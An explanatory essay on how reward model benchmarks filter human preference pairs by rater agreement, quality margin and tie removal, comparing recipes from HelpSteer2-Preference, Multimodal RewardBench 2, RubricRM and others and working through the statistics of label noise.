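# Filtering human preference pairs by rater agreement and quality gap in reward model benchmarks

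## Preference pairs, raters' votes and the kinds of close pair

A reward model scores responses to prompts. Developers train one because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The model learns from many thousands of these choices to predict which responses people prefer, and its score replaces human judgment where asking a person would be too slow or too expensive. A reward model benchmark tests how well the model predicts human preferences. It consists of pairs of responses that people have already compared, and the model gets a pair right if it ranks the two responses as those people did.

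Builders of reward model benchmarks often show the same two responses to several raters. Many then keep only the pairs on which the raters agreed, or in which one response was rated well above the other. Builders usually drop ties too. They filter pairs this way because a benchmark needs a reliable answer key, but the pairs they discard also tend to be the difficult ones.

### The reward model and its uses

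A preference pair is one prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The people who compare the responses are called raters here, and annotators or labelers in some of the literature. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) present *RewardBench* as the first toolkit for benchmarking reward models. The reward model scores each response separately and wins if the chosen one scores higher. Accuracy is the percentage of wins, and guessing gets 50%. Every pair in a test set counts equally, so ranking a dreadful answer above a good one lowers accuracy exactly as much as picking the wrong one of two nearly identical paragraphs.

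The language model that the reward is meant to improve is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. A policy is a probability distribution over responses to a given prompt. Best-of-n sampling is one of the two main ways developers use the reward with a policy. They draw n responses and keep the one the reward model scores highest, which leaves the policy unchanged. The n can be small. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for models that handle text and images together, used eight.

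The other way is policy gradient training. An algorithm draws responses from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) gives the usual objective, which is to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of a reference model, normally the one training started from, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring response whatever the margin, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Policy gradient training also depends on the size of the differences between them. Both best-of-n and policy gradient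 training count as policy optimization.

### From quality gap to scattered votes

The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which also underlies chess ratings. Write r(A) and r(B) for the quality of two responses. The chance that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the gap between them:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ = r(A) − r(B)

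The chance is one half at Δ = 0 and approaches 1, without reaching it, as A's lead in score grows. Developers usually train a reward model by fitting r to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, with a loss of −log P(chosen over rejected) for each pair. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so the absolute level of a score has no meaning.

If raters vote independently and must pick a side, the formula also determines how often they agree. The values in the table are calculated from the formula under these assumptions.

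| Gap Δ | One rater picks the better response | Two raters agree | Three raters are unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (no better response) | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% | 29% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 41% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 69% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 86% |

When the quality gap is small, votes scatter even if every rater is careful. Raters can also agree when there is no gap: three raters who must choose between two equally good responses will be unanimous by chance one time in four. Δ is measured in log-odds, the natural scale of the reward model, so a rating of "slightly better" on a form can't be read as a Δ of 1.

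*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions needed for raters' choices to follow the Bradley-Terry curve. Each response has a single fixed utility. Each rater adds a personal bias to each response's utility and picks the response with the higher total, with no further randomness. The difference between a rater's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, which is the same for every prompt and every pair of responses. The formula follows from these assumptions because A wins exactly when its lead in utility outweighs the difference in bias. Gaussian biases give the older Thurstone model instead, whose curve has a very similar shape.

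If biases vary by the same amount on every pair, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, a split vote can only mean a small gap. But suppose half of all raters strongly prefer a terse answer, the other half strongly prefer a long one, and all of them would vote the same way next week. The model can't distinguish this pair from two responses that nobody can tell apart, because its best-fitting gap is zero for both.

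There is some evidence that the curve fits. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) plots the accuracy of Anthropic's reward models against the score gap and compares it with the logistic curve. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the curve very closely, and models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. But the datasets included a comparison only if the rater expressed a preference stronger than the weakest one available, so the plot largely excludes the pairs most likely to show a misfit near Δ = 0.

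*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like it when a chatbot uses what it remembers about them, gives more direct evidence about slight preferences. Ten participants came back after three days and judged the same pairs again, with their earlier answers hidden. They chose the same side in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first said "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had said "slightly better". The difference is in the direction the model predicts, but the numbers are small and it is less than one and a half standard errors. The form also had an "about the same" option, so some participants who didn't choose the same side again may have chosen a tie rather than the other side. The result is still interesting because participants were disagreeing with their own earlier answers, which differences of taste between raters cannot explain.

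### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports raw agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, which the researchers called poor. This is weaker agreement than it sounds, because two raters who each chose at random would still agree on about half the pairs.

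Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If chance agreement is 50%, the 63% above gives a κ of (0.63 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.26. Cohen's kappa is for two raters, and Fleiss's kappa is a similar measure for larger groups.

Plain kappa treats all disagreements as equal, so it is a poor fit for a graded scale. Several datasets therefore report quadratic-weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two votes. On a scale from −3 to 3, votes of 1 and −1 are two points apart and get a weight of 4, while votes of 3 and −3 are six points apart and get a weight of 36. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, uses the weighted version so that clashes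 between strong opposite preferences count for much more than clashes between slight ones.

Before any filtering, the weighted agreement figures are modest. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.268 for MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset. For HelpSteer2, it inferred each preference from the separate scores a rater had given the two responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) measured direct comparisons from the same data collection and got 0.489, so the way raters are asked evidently affects how much they agree.

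These numbers are not enough to determine whether the raters were at fault. If every pair in a pool had Δ = 1 (the third row of the table above), raters who followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly would agree on 61% of the pairs, for an unweighted kappa of about 0.21. That is lower than the Anthropic figure, even though these raters would not have been careless.

### The three filters

An agreement filter keeps a pair only if enough raters gave the same or similar verdicts. The majority share, the fraction of raters who gave the most common verdict, is the normal measure of how many agreed. The spread, the highest vote minus the lowest, measures how similar the verdicts were.

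A margin filter keeps a pair only if the rated quality gap exceeds a threshold. When a pair has several votes, the gap is usually the absolute value of their mean. The threshold applies directly to the vote if there is only one per pair. After its retest, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the "much better" pairs, reducing its usable judgments from 821 to 291.

Tie removal means dropping the pairs that raters judged equal, or leaving them out of the accuracy count. This can be a lot of material. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes experiments on MultiPref that ignored tied preferences in both training and evaluation, and ties made up 26.32% of the individual votes in the version of the dataset it used. (Variants of the Bradley–Terry model that give ties a probability of their own also exist, such as the one in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024).)

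Developers seldom apply only one rule. *HelpSteer2-Preference* is a training set, but it is a good example of how rules are combined. Between three and five raters judged each pair on a scale from −3 to 3, which had no zero so that raters had to choose a side. Wang and colleagues kept the three votes closest to one another and discarded the pair if those votes spread over more than two points (10% of pairs). They then averaged the three votes, rounded the average to a whole number, and discarded the pair if the result was 0 (22%). Weighted kappa rose from 0.489 on the raw votes to 0.843 after the first two steps and 0.878 at the end.

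Those last two figures describe only the votes that were kept. Setting aside outlying votes raises agreement almost automatically, and it can hide disagreement about individual pairs. Suppose five raters vote 3, 3, 3, −3 and −3. The three closest votes are 3, 3 and 3, with a spread of zero, so under the stated rule the pair enters the dataset as a strong, unanimous preference even though its raters split three to two.

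### Five ways for three raters to vote

The table shows how three filters treat five example patterns of votes from three raters, who vote on a scale from −3 (B is much better) through 0 (equal) to 3 (A is much better). One agreement filter requires unanimity, another allows a spread of at most 2, and a strict margin filter requires a mean above 1 or below −1.

| Pair | Votes | Mean | Spread | Majority share | Unanimity | Spread at most 2 | Margin above 1 |
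|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2, 2, 3 | 2.33 | 1 | 3/3 for A | keep | keep | keep |
| Agreed tie | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/3 for "equal" | keep | keep | drop |
| Near-tie | 1, −1, 1 | 0.33 | 2 | 2/3 for A | drop | keep | drop |
| Divided | 3, −3, 3 | 1 | 6 | 2/3 for A | drop | drop | drop |
| Unanimous but slight | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 3/3 for A | keep | keep | drop |

The near-tie and the divided pair both have a majority of two votes to one. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to either set of votes alone gives a gap of the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. But the near-tie's raters saw little difference between the responses, and any of them might have voted the other way on another day, whereas all three raters of the divided pair had strong preferences. A rule based on majority share cannot separate these cases, but the spread can, because it is 2 for the near-tie and 6 for the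 divided pair. Majority share is also a coarse measure with three raters and no tie option, since it is always either two thirds or one, and the only threshold that removes any pairs is unanimity.

The mean also can't distinguish the divided pair from the pair on which everybody slightly preferred A, because it is 1 for both. Any margin filter that uses the mean must therefore keep both pairs or drop both. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 lets both in.

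That unanimous slight preference is the hardest of the five to interpret. It passes any agreement filter but fails the strict margin filter. Perhaps response B contains one misspelt name, which every rater noticed and none thought serious. In that case the label is very reliable, but the margin filter discards it anyway. Or perhaps the two responses are equally good and all three raters chose the same one by chance. Three votes are too few to tell which explanation is right, and a fourth and fifth rater would help more than any threshold. An agreement filter tests how many raters prefer the same response, while a margin filter tests how much better they think it is.

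The agreed tie also passes both agreement filters, so builders who want to exclude it need to apply a margin filter or remove ties explicitly. Accuracy is undefined on an agreed tie because it has no chosen response.

Close pairs are near-ties and agreed ties, where the two responses are about equally good as far as the raters can tell. Divided pairs are not close in this sense, even when the vote is evenly split.

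Neither close pairs nor divided ones are rare. The *HelpSteer2-Preference* recipe allows a fairly exact count of near-ties. Raters could not vote 0, and the three retained votes could span at most two points, so three votes could average near zero only if two were 1 and one was −1, or the reverse. Wang and colleagues dropped 22% of the pairs that had passed the agreement filter because their average rounded to 0. Apart from some pairs with fewer than three usable votes, these were all near-ties. Calling such an average a tie would be misleading, since no rater had said the responses were equal.

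Zhang and colleagues found that 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2 were divided, with some raters significantly preferring one response and others the other. They attribute most disagreement to individual taste and ambiguous prompts rather than mistakes. But the votes on a single pair aren't enough to identify the cause, because a vote of −3 alongside two votes of 3 may come from a person with different tastes or from one who mixed up the two responses.

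Published rules can be less tidy than those in the table. Hu and colleagues had three raters judge each pair on a seven-point scale and dropped it if the spread exceeded 4, if the majority vote was a tie, or if the average fell too close to the midpoint, "within the 3.0-4.0 range". Their spread rule is looser than NVIDIA's, since votes of 2, −2 and 2 pass it. If the seven points run from 1 to 7, the midpoint is 4, and the stated range extends only below it. The near-tie from the table would then be kept if it averaged 4.33 and dropped if it averaged 3.67, depending on which response came first. The wording is probably loose and the actual filter symmetrical, but readers need this level of detail to know which close pairs a benchmark contains.

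Developers give more than one explanation for the pairs they discard. *HelpSteer3-Preference* excludes pairs with a wide spread of ratings because the spread suggests either that the task was too subjective or that raters missed something important. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes its two-point threshold as a balance between keeping data and limiting noise, and grants that raters can differ through inherent subjectivity or personal preference without having misunderstood anything. If a rater missed an error, the label is bad and a benchmark is better without it. If the raters read carefully and still differed, or agreed that the difference was slight, the votes record something true about the two responses, possibly something a policy in training would need to get right. The same rule removes both kinds of pair, which leaves open whether the filters mostly remove bad labels or hard and important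 judgments.

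## How benchmark builders filter their pairs

Benchmark builders combine agreement filters, margin filters and tie removal in different ways, and some also filter the pairs before people see them. Multimodal RewardBench 2, a text-and-image benchmark that Hu and colleagues published in December 2025 and revised in January 2026, uses all of these methods. Its builders removed pairs that were easy for models before showing the rest to people, then removed the ones people found hard.

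### Nine model judges

The benchmark has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: making an image from a text prompt, editing an image, writing a response that mixes text with images, and reasoning about images. For the first three tasks, Hu and colleagues took most of their prompts from existing benchmarks, wrote some new ones, and collected responses from between 7 and 11 models.

Nine multimodal models then judged every pair. Five were commercial models from OpenAI and Google, and four were open models, the smallest with 4 billion parameters. Each model judged every pair twice, once with the responses in each order, because models tend to favour whichever response comes first. This gave 18 verdicts per pair. Hu and colleagues called a pair easy and dropped it if at least 90% of the verdicts (17 or 18) were the same.

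That threshold is lenient. A judge that always picks the first response casts one vote for each side, so two such judges are enough to keep a pair, whatever the other seven prefer. This arithmetic supports Hu and colleagues' argument that the high threshold and the mix of judges make the filter remove only nearly trivial pairs.

But the models compared the images before any person did, so the filter treats a pair that every model gets right the same as one that every model gets wrong. If a prompt asks for six people and all nine judge models prefer an attractive image with only five, the pair counts as easy and never reaches a rater. Hu and colleagues dropped unanimous pairs because such pairs reveal little about how reward models differ. This is true in both cases, but a mistake that all the models share would still be worth knowing about. Hu and colleagues also tested the nine judges along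 with other models, so the benchmark's pairs depend partly on where some of the tested models disagreed.

### Three raters and an oddly numbered scale

Hu and colleagues sent the remaining pairs to professional raters hired through the data company Surge AI at $85 an hour. Three raters judged each pair without knowing which models had produced it. They first scored the two responses separately on four-point scales for qualities such as faithfulness to the prompt and freedom from visual errors. They then gave an overall preference and explained it in writing.

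This produced about 17,700 votes on 5,900 pairs. Hu and colleagues dropped pairs with a spread above 4, an average between 3.0 and 4.0, or a tied majority, and kept 3,000 pairs, or about half. They kept exactly 1,000 for each task, so they were probably filling a quota, and the three rules alone may have removed somewhat less than half.

The excluded range, 3.0 to 4.0, is lopsided on a seven-point scale. So is the rule for turning ratings into preferences, which counts 5 to 7 as preferring A, 1 and 2 as preferring B, and 3 and 4 as ties. But the paper's appendix lists only six options on the rating form. A rater could say that A was significantly better, that A was marginally better, or "Unsure or A is negligibly better", and there were three matching options for B. If those options are numbered 1 to 6, the midpoint is 3.5, the excluded range is symmetrical, and the two ratings that count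 as ties are the two "unsure" options. Hu and colleagues don't say how they numbered the options, so this is an inference, but it explains everything except the references to a seventh point.

The effect of the spread rule depends on how the scale is numbered. On a scale from 1 to 6, the largest possible spread is 5, so a limit of 4 removes a pair only when one rater found A significantly better and another found B significantly better. The other two rules must then remove most of the pairs.

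HelpSteer2-Preference also uses a six-option scale with no neutral choice, but Wang and colleagues allowed a spread of no more than 2 and dropped pairs whose average vote rounded to zero. The next table applies both filters to the same sets of three votes, assuming that Hu and colleagues' options run from 1 to 6. It labels the three options on each side strong, middle and weak.

| Three votes | Hu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
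|---|---|---|
| Three weak for A | drop | keep |
| Two weak for A, one strong for A | drop | keep |
| Two weak for A, one weak for B | drop | drop |
| Two middle for A, one weak for B | keep | drop |
| Two strong for A, one middle for B | keep | drop |
| Two strong for A, one strong for B | drop | drop |

The recipes give different results on four of the six rows. HelpSteer2-Preference keeps a pair on which everyone slightly preferred the same response, while Multimodal RewardBench 2 counts it as a tie. This is partly because the forms are worded differently, and "slightly better" is a firmer statement than "unsure or negligibly better". Multimodal RewardBench 2 can also keep a pair that HelpSteer2-Preference excludes, such as one on which two raters strongly preferred A and the third preferred B. Such pairs can't be common, since Hu and colleagues report 95.6% agreement between raters on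 the pairs they kept. Still, saying only that both datasets excluded pairs with too much disagreement hides the opposite ways they treat slight preferences and dissenting votes.

The votes are also not fully independent. The company that supplied the raters ran automated checks for disagreement. Its reviewers then compared related tasks, considered whether each disagreement was well founded, and changed votes where they thought it necessary. Some of these changes will have fixed real mistakes, but a pair that would have failed one of the three rules may have passed after a change. Hu and colleagues don't say how many votes changed.

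The reasoning task needed a different method because its prompts have correct answers. Three raters judged single responses instead of pairs, and saw only responses that reached the correct answer. Hu and colleagues discarded responses on which the raters disagreed. In each pair, all three raters found the chosen response's reasoning free of major errors. The rejected response either reaches the correct answer through reasoning that all three found seriously wrong (324 pairs) or reaches a wrong answer (676 pairs). No margin filter is necessary, because every pair has one sound response and one faulty one.

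### Filters for clear preferences

Wang and colleagues left a neutral option off their form so that raters would look closely at small differences, though raters could still mark both responses invalid. They later discarded the near-ties because they feared that such low-confidence labels would add noise to training. After this step and the spread rule, which keeps only pairs on which raters agree, 7,118 pairs remained, about 70% of the original number. Of these, 352 form a validation set.

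The fine judgments that remain after filtering carry information. Wang and colleagues' raters had also scored each response separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale. When two responses had the same score, the direct comparison still produced an overall preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. A benchmark builder who derived preferences from the separate scores alone would have recorded these pairs as ties.

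*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced Omni-RewardBench, a benchmark covering text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Each pair comes with a written criterion, which is meant to prevent some disagreements between raters. Raters choose the response that is better by that criterion or call the two tied. Two people who disagree about whether a detailed answer is better than a short one, for example, can still agree about which is more detailed.

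Three doctoral students in computer science did all the annotation. Jin and colleagues removed 23% of the examples because the criterion was invalid, then another 15% because the students' preferences conflicted. This left 3,725 pairs, which is 65% of the original total if the 15% refers to the examples left after the first cut, or 62% if it refers to the original total. Jin and colleagues kept agreed ties and score models both with and without them. The other methods in this group either remove agreed ties or can't produce them.

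Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply a stricter rule in *RubricRM*, which presents a reward model for generated and edited images. They wanted to test the model on GenAI-Bench, an existing set of about 1,700 comparisons, but found that some images didn't match their prompts and some labels were wrong. So they removed ties and pairs in which both images were bad, then had three experts relabel the rest. The new version, GenAI-Bench-Verified, includes only pairs for which all three experts agreed with the original label.

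If the original label counts as a vote, this rule requires four unanimous votes. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, four independent raters would all agree on roughly 82% of pairs with a gap of 3, 60% with a gap of 2, and 29% with a gap of 1. The rule therefore removes not only bad labels, which Kan and colleagues set out to do, but also most pairs with small gaps, even if nobody made a mistake on them. And when all three experts agree that the original label is wrong, the rule discards the pair instead of correcting it. Kan and colleagues sensibly wanted the new version to stay compatible with the old one, but this means losing some pairs that have a clear answer.

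Kan and colleagues also applied a margin filter, but only to training pairs built from new images, which they made to fill gaps in the existing datasets that supply most of their training pairs. Three experts rated each new image on a ten-point scale, and a pair was kept only if the two scores were more than 5 points apart and all three experts preferred the same image. Nearly every pair that passed therefore contains a good image and a bad one.

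An agreement filter needs at least two raters, but only one person can judge some preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a 2026 study of chatbots that remember their users, each participant compared a response that drew on their own memories with one that did not. Only the participant could say which response they would rather receive, so their own rating of the preference's strength was the only information about how clear it was.

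The study had already selected for visible differences. For each participant, a language model screened 100 pairs and picked the 15 in which memory had changed the response most. After its retest, the study kept only "much better" judgments for both training and testing, and these were 35% of the judgments that had passed the quality checks. It dropped 382 "slightly better" judgments, the largest group, and 148 ties, so the reported accuracy applies to about a third of participants' judgments of their own chatbots.

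### Looking for small gaps

Other builders want pairs that are close in quality, because a benchmark full of obvious choices can't separate good reward models from mediocre ones. In *EditReward*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built EditReward-Bench, a test for image editing. They took 500 groups of edited images, giving priority to those with close scores. Three experts scored every image from 1 to 4, separately for instruction following and visual quality. A model must rank two, three or four edits of the same picture, and it gets credit only if it orders every pair in the group correctly.

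It is harder to say whether the labels on these close groups are reliable. Wu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like weighted kappa, and found 0.66 for instruction following and 0.61 for visual quality. The larger dataset from which the groups came had similar values (0.68 and 0.57), so choosing close groups did not make the raters less consistent. But these figures measure agreement on the score of a single image. Raters could easily agree that two edits both deserve about a 3 and disagree about which is better. If the final scores are averages of three ratings, one rater changing a score by one point moves the average by a third of a point, enough to erase a gap of that size.

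EditReward-Bench doesn't seem to exclude ties. Random guessing gets 25.8% of its two-image comparisons right, but would get 50% if one image always won. The answer key must therefore allow at least one other outcome, probably a tie.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, set a maximum quality gap instead of a minimum. The benchmark tests whether reward models can judge long research reports written by AI systems. The reports answer questions from two older benchmarks, and two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, scored them using those benchmarks' scoring guides. The researchers then grouped reports on the same question into pairs, triplets and quadruplets. They excluded any group whose best and worst reports were more than 10 points apart on a 100-point scale, or 30 points for questions from the second benchmark. (An appendix mentions only the 10-point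 limit, but its example from the second benchmark has scores of 55.6 and 33.3, so the higher limit must have been used.) The reports in a group also had to be within 10% of each other in length, so that a model could not do well just by preferring longer reports.

Ten points out of 100 sounds like a small gap, but on the first benchmark's scale it isn't. That benchmark compares each report with a reference report and calculates

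final score = report's raw score / (report's raw score + reference's raw score)

A report as good as the reference gets 50, and most scores fall in a narrow band. A report that gets 55 has a raw score 1.22 times the reference's, and one that gets 45 has a raw score 0.82 times the reference's, so the better report's raw score is almost one and a half times the worse one's. In the 55.6 to 33.3 example from the second benchmark, the better report covered 10 of the 18 weighted points in the scoring guide and the worse report covered 6. These limits remove the most lopsided groups, but a careful reader could probably choose between the reports in many of the remaining pairs without trouble.

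The labels also come from models, so Liu and colleagues took several steps to make them more trustworthy. For the first benchmark, at least three of the four component scores had to follow the same order as the total. For the second, another language model had to agree with o3-mini. Three annotators with doctoral training then independently ranked the reports in each group. They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussing their differences. Liu and colleagues dropped the groups without a consensus, since each report might have different strengths. This agreement filter probably removes many of the closest groups that the upper limit allowed.

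In this kind of check, people can reject a model's label, but they did not choose the candidates. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that testing language models on labels from language models risks circularity, and they left the two main judges out of the test. They did include GPT-4.1, which had scored some reports at an early stage. It was the most accurate model on pairs (91.9%) but picked the best of three only 60.1% of the time, well behind several others, so there is no clear sign that its earlier role helped.

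### The recipes side by side

The shares in the table can't be compared directly because they are percentages of different starting sets. The 51% for Multimodal RewardBench 2 excludes whatever the nine model judges had already removed, and the 35% for the memory study is a share of only the pairs a language model had already chosen, 15 out of every 100. HelpSteer2-Preference is mainly a training set, but the table includes it because its rules are described in detail.

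| Benchmark | Date | Raters per pair | Rule | Share kept | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues | 2024 | 3 to 5, closest three votes used | Drop if spread is above 2 or average rounds to 0 | About 70% | No tie option; near-zero averages dropped |
| Omni-RewardBench, Jin and colleagues | 2025 | 3 | Drop invalid criteria, then conflicting preferences | 62% or 65% | Kept; scores given with and without them |
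| EditReward-Bench, Wu and colleagues | 2025 | 3 per image | Give priority to small score differences | 500 groups selected | Apparently kept |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, first three tasks, Hu and colleagues | 2025, revised 2026 | 9 model judges, then 3 people | Drop if models are 90% unanimous; then drop if spread is above 4, average is 3.0 to 4.0, or majority is a tie | About 51% of pairs that people rated | Dropped |
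| Multimodal RewardBench 2, reasoning task, Hu and colleagues | 2025, revised 2026 | 3 per response | Pair unanimously sound reasoning with unanimously faulty reasoning or a wrong answer | 1,000 pairs built | Cannot occur |
| GenAI-Bench-Verified, Kan and colleagues | 2026 | 3, plus the original label | Keep only if all agree | A subset of about 1,700 comparisons | Dropped |
| Memory study, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 2026 | 1, the user | Keep only "much better" | 35% | Dropped |
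| DeepResearch RewardBench, Liu and colleagues | 2026 | Model judges, then 3 people | Drop if more than 10 or 30 points apart, or if people reach no consensus | Not given; 331 groups remain | Groups with no clear winner dropped |

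## The argument for filtering: noisy labels blur comparisons

Some labels in any benchmark are wrong, and wrong labels make reward models look more alike than they are. For filtering to help, close pairs must also have more than their share of the wrong labels, the errors must not favour one model over another, and the benefit of removing the errors must outweigh the loss of pairs. Close pairs do have less reliable labels, but whether the other two conditions hold depends on the benchmark and the models.

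### How wrong labels shrink a difference

Suppose that a share e of the labels is wrong, and that a reward model truly ranks a share a of the pairs correctly. The model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. If label errors are independent of the model's errors, then

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If a random fraction e of the labels is wrong, a perfect model scores 1 − e, while a model that guesses still scores 50%. Wrong labels move every score towards 50%, and the difference between two models' scores is multiplied by 1 − 2e.

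A smaller difference in accuracy between two models takes more pairs to detect. When both models judge the same pairs, only the pairs they rank differently affect the measured difference. A wrong label on one of these pairs marks the wrong model as correct, but the number of such pairs stays the same. The random variation therefore stays about the same while the difference shrinks. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, the number of pairs needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)².

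The table shows this for two models with true accuracies of 80% and 77% that rank 15% of pairs differently. The last column gives the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

| Wrong labels | Perfect model's score | The two models' scores | Difference (points) | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 80.0% and 77.0% | 3.0 | 1,300 |
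| 10% | 90% | 74.0% and 71.6% | 2.4 | 2,000 |
| 20% | 80% | 68.0% and 66.2% | 1.8 | 3,600 |
| 30% | 70% | 62.0% and 60.8% | 1.2 | 8,200 |
| 40% | 60% | 56.0% and 55.4% | 0.6 | 33,000 |

With 10% wrong labels, this comparison needs only about 1.6 times as many pairs as it would with no wrong labels, but with 40% it needs 25 times as many. RewardBench's 2,985 pairs would be enough with 10% wrong labels but not with 20%.

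### How many labels are wrong

Agreement between raters gives a rough estimate of e. If two raters independently err on a share e of pairs each, they agree on a share r = (1 − e)² + e². This rearranges to (1 − 2e)² = 2r − 1, so the number of pairs needed grows by a factor of 1/(2r − 1). The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers implies that about 24% of labels are wrong and that a comparison needs 3.8 times as many pairs. This estimate counts differences of taste as errors and misses errors that both raters make.

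Lambert and colleagues gave poor labels as one reason for building RewardBench. Citing another group's work, they wrote that older test sets, including OpenAI's set of summaries and one from Anthropic, are known to have accuracy ceilings between 60 and 70% because raters disagree. If a perfect model scored in that range, 30 to 40% of the labels would be wrong. But on their leaderboard, the reward model UltraRM-13b averages 77.2% over four older sets that include both of these. The 60 to 70% may actually be the rate at which raters agree with each other. Two raters who agree that often would each be right on 72 to 82% of pairs, so a perfect model could also score 72 to 82%.

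Some higher estimates of label noise are hard to believe as rates of random error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) counts 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset, as noisy, and 48% in SHP, a Stanford dataset. If the same shares of random errors held in RewardBench's versions of these sets, even a perfect model would score only 61% and 52% on them. UltraRM-13b would then have needed about 98% on the other two sets to reach its average.

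RewardBench seems to have very good labels. Lambert and colleagues built many of its pairs around a checkable reason for preferring one response, such as a bug in the code or an incorrect fact in the other. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, tested the labels where errors were most likely. They sampled 50 pairs from those that their ten best reward models most often got wrong, and three doctoral students in language processing relabelled each pair. The majority vote matched the original label on 49 of the 50 pairs.

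This is a demanding test, because every good model appears to make a mistake on a pair with a wrong label. It is also small enough that, with one mismatch in 50, the true mismatch rate could be as high as one in ten. Still, the models were clearly at fault on most of the pairs they missed, so a pair can be hard for models and have a reliable label. For example, a single bug may barely change the text of a program but be a decisive reason to reject it. This supports checking labels carefully, but not keeping only pairs whose responses look very different.

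### Slight preferences are less reliable

In the retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated 68% of all 75 verdicts, including 73.9% of the "much better" ones and 58.6% of the "slightly better" ones. If the two sessions are treated as two raters, these rates imply that about 15% of the "much better" verdicts and about 29% of the "slightly better" ones were wrong. Both error rates are probably too high, since some of the changed verdicts may have been ties. They are also imprecise, because the true repeat rate for slight preferences could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 74%.

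Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, provide more data, though they used GPT-4 as the judge and a reward model's scores to measure how close two responses were. They trained the reward model on HH-RLHF, sorted 512 training pairs by the gap between the two responses' scores, and had GPT-4 judge each pair 12 times. Among the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on more than half, and it matched the original labels 83% of the time. Among the fifth with the smallest gaps, it was unanimous on fewer than 40% and matched the labels less than 50% of the time.

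The same pattern appears in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of open chat models. Meta's reward models were most accurate on pairs that raters had marked "significantly better", and their accuracy fell gradually as the responses became more similar. Raters also agreed less on similar pairs. The drop in accuracy alone is weak evidence that the reward models judged similar pairs worse, because wrong labels also lower the measured score. A model with a true accuracy of 85% on all pairs would score 81.5% where 5% of the labels are wrong and 64% where 30% are wrong.

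*Llama 2* also states that accuracy on the more distinct pairs "matters the most" for improving the chat model. If that were generally true, benchmark builders would lose little by dropping close pairs, even accurately labeled ones. But the report presents no experiment to support the claim, which concerns one model family from 2023.

### Whether unreliable pairs are worth dropping

Dropping a noisy pair also makes the benchmark smaller, so it helps only if the label is quite unreliable. Suppose two models truly differ by the same amount on all kinds of pairs, and let e be the chance that a pair's label is wrong. The signal in the comparison then grows with the sum of 1 − 2e over the pairs, while the random variation grows with the square root of their number. A few extra pairs therefore sharpen the comparison if their 1 − 2e is more than half the average for the rest. If 10% of the other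 labels are wrong, a pair is worth keeping as long as its label has less than a 30% chance of being wrong.

By this standard the memory study may have thrown away useful pairs when it dropped its 382 "slightly better" judgments. With error rates of 15% and 29%, adding them back to the 291 it kept would have sharpened a comparison between two models about as much as collecting 110 more "much better" judgments. On the other hand, if the true repeat rate for slight preferences were only 50%, they would carry no information and dropping them would be right. The retest was too small to settle this. (A builder can also ask more raters about a doubtful pair instead of dropping it.)

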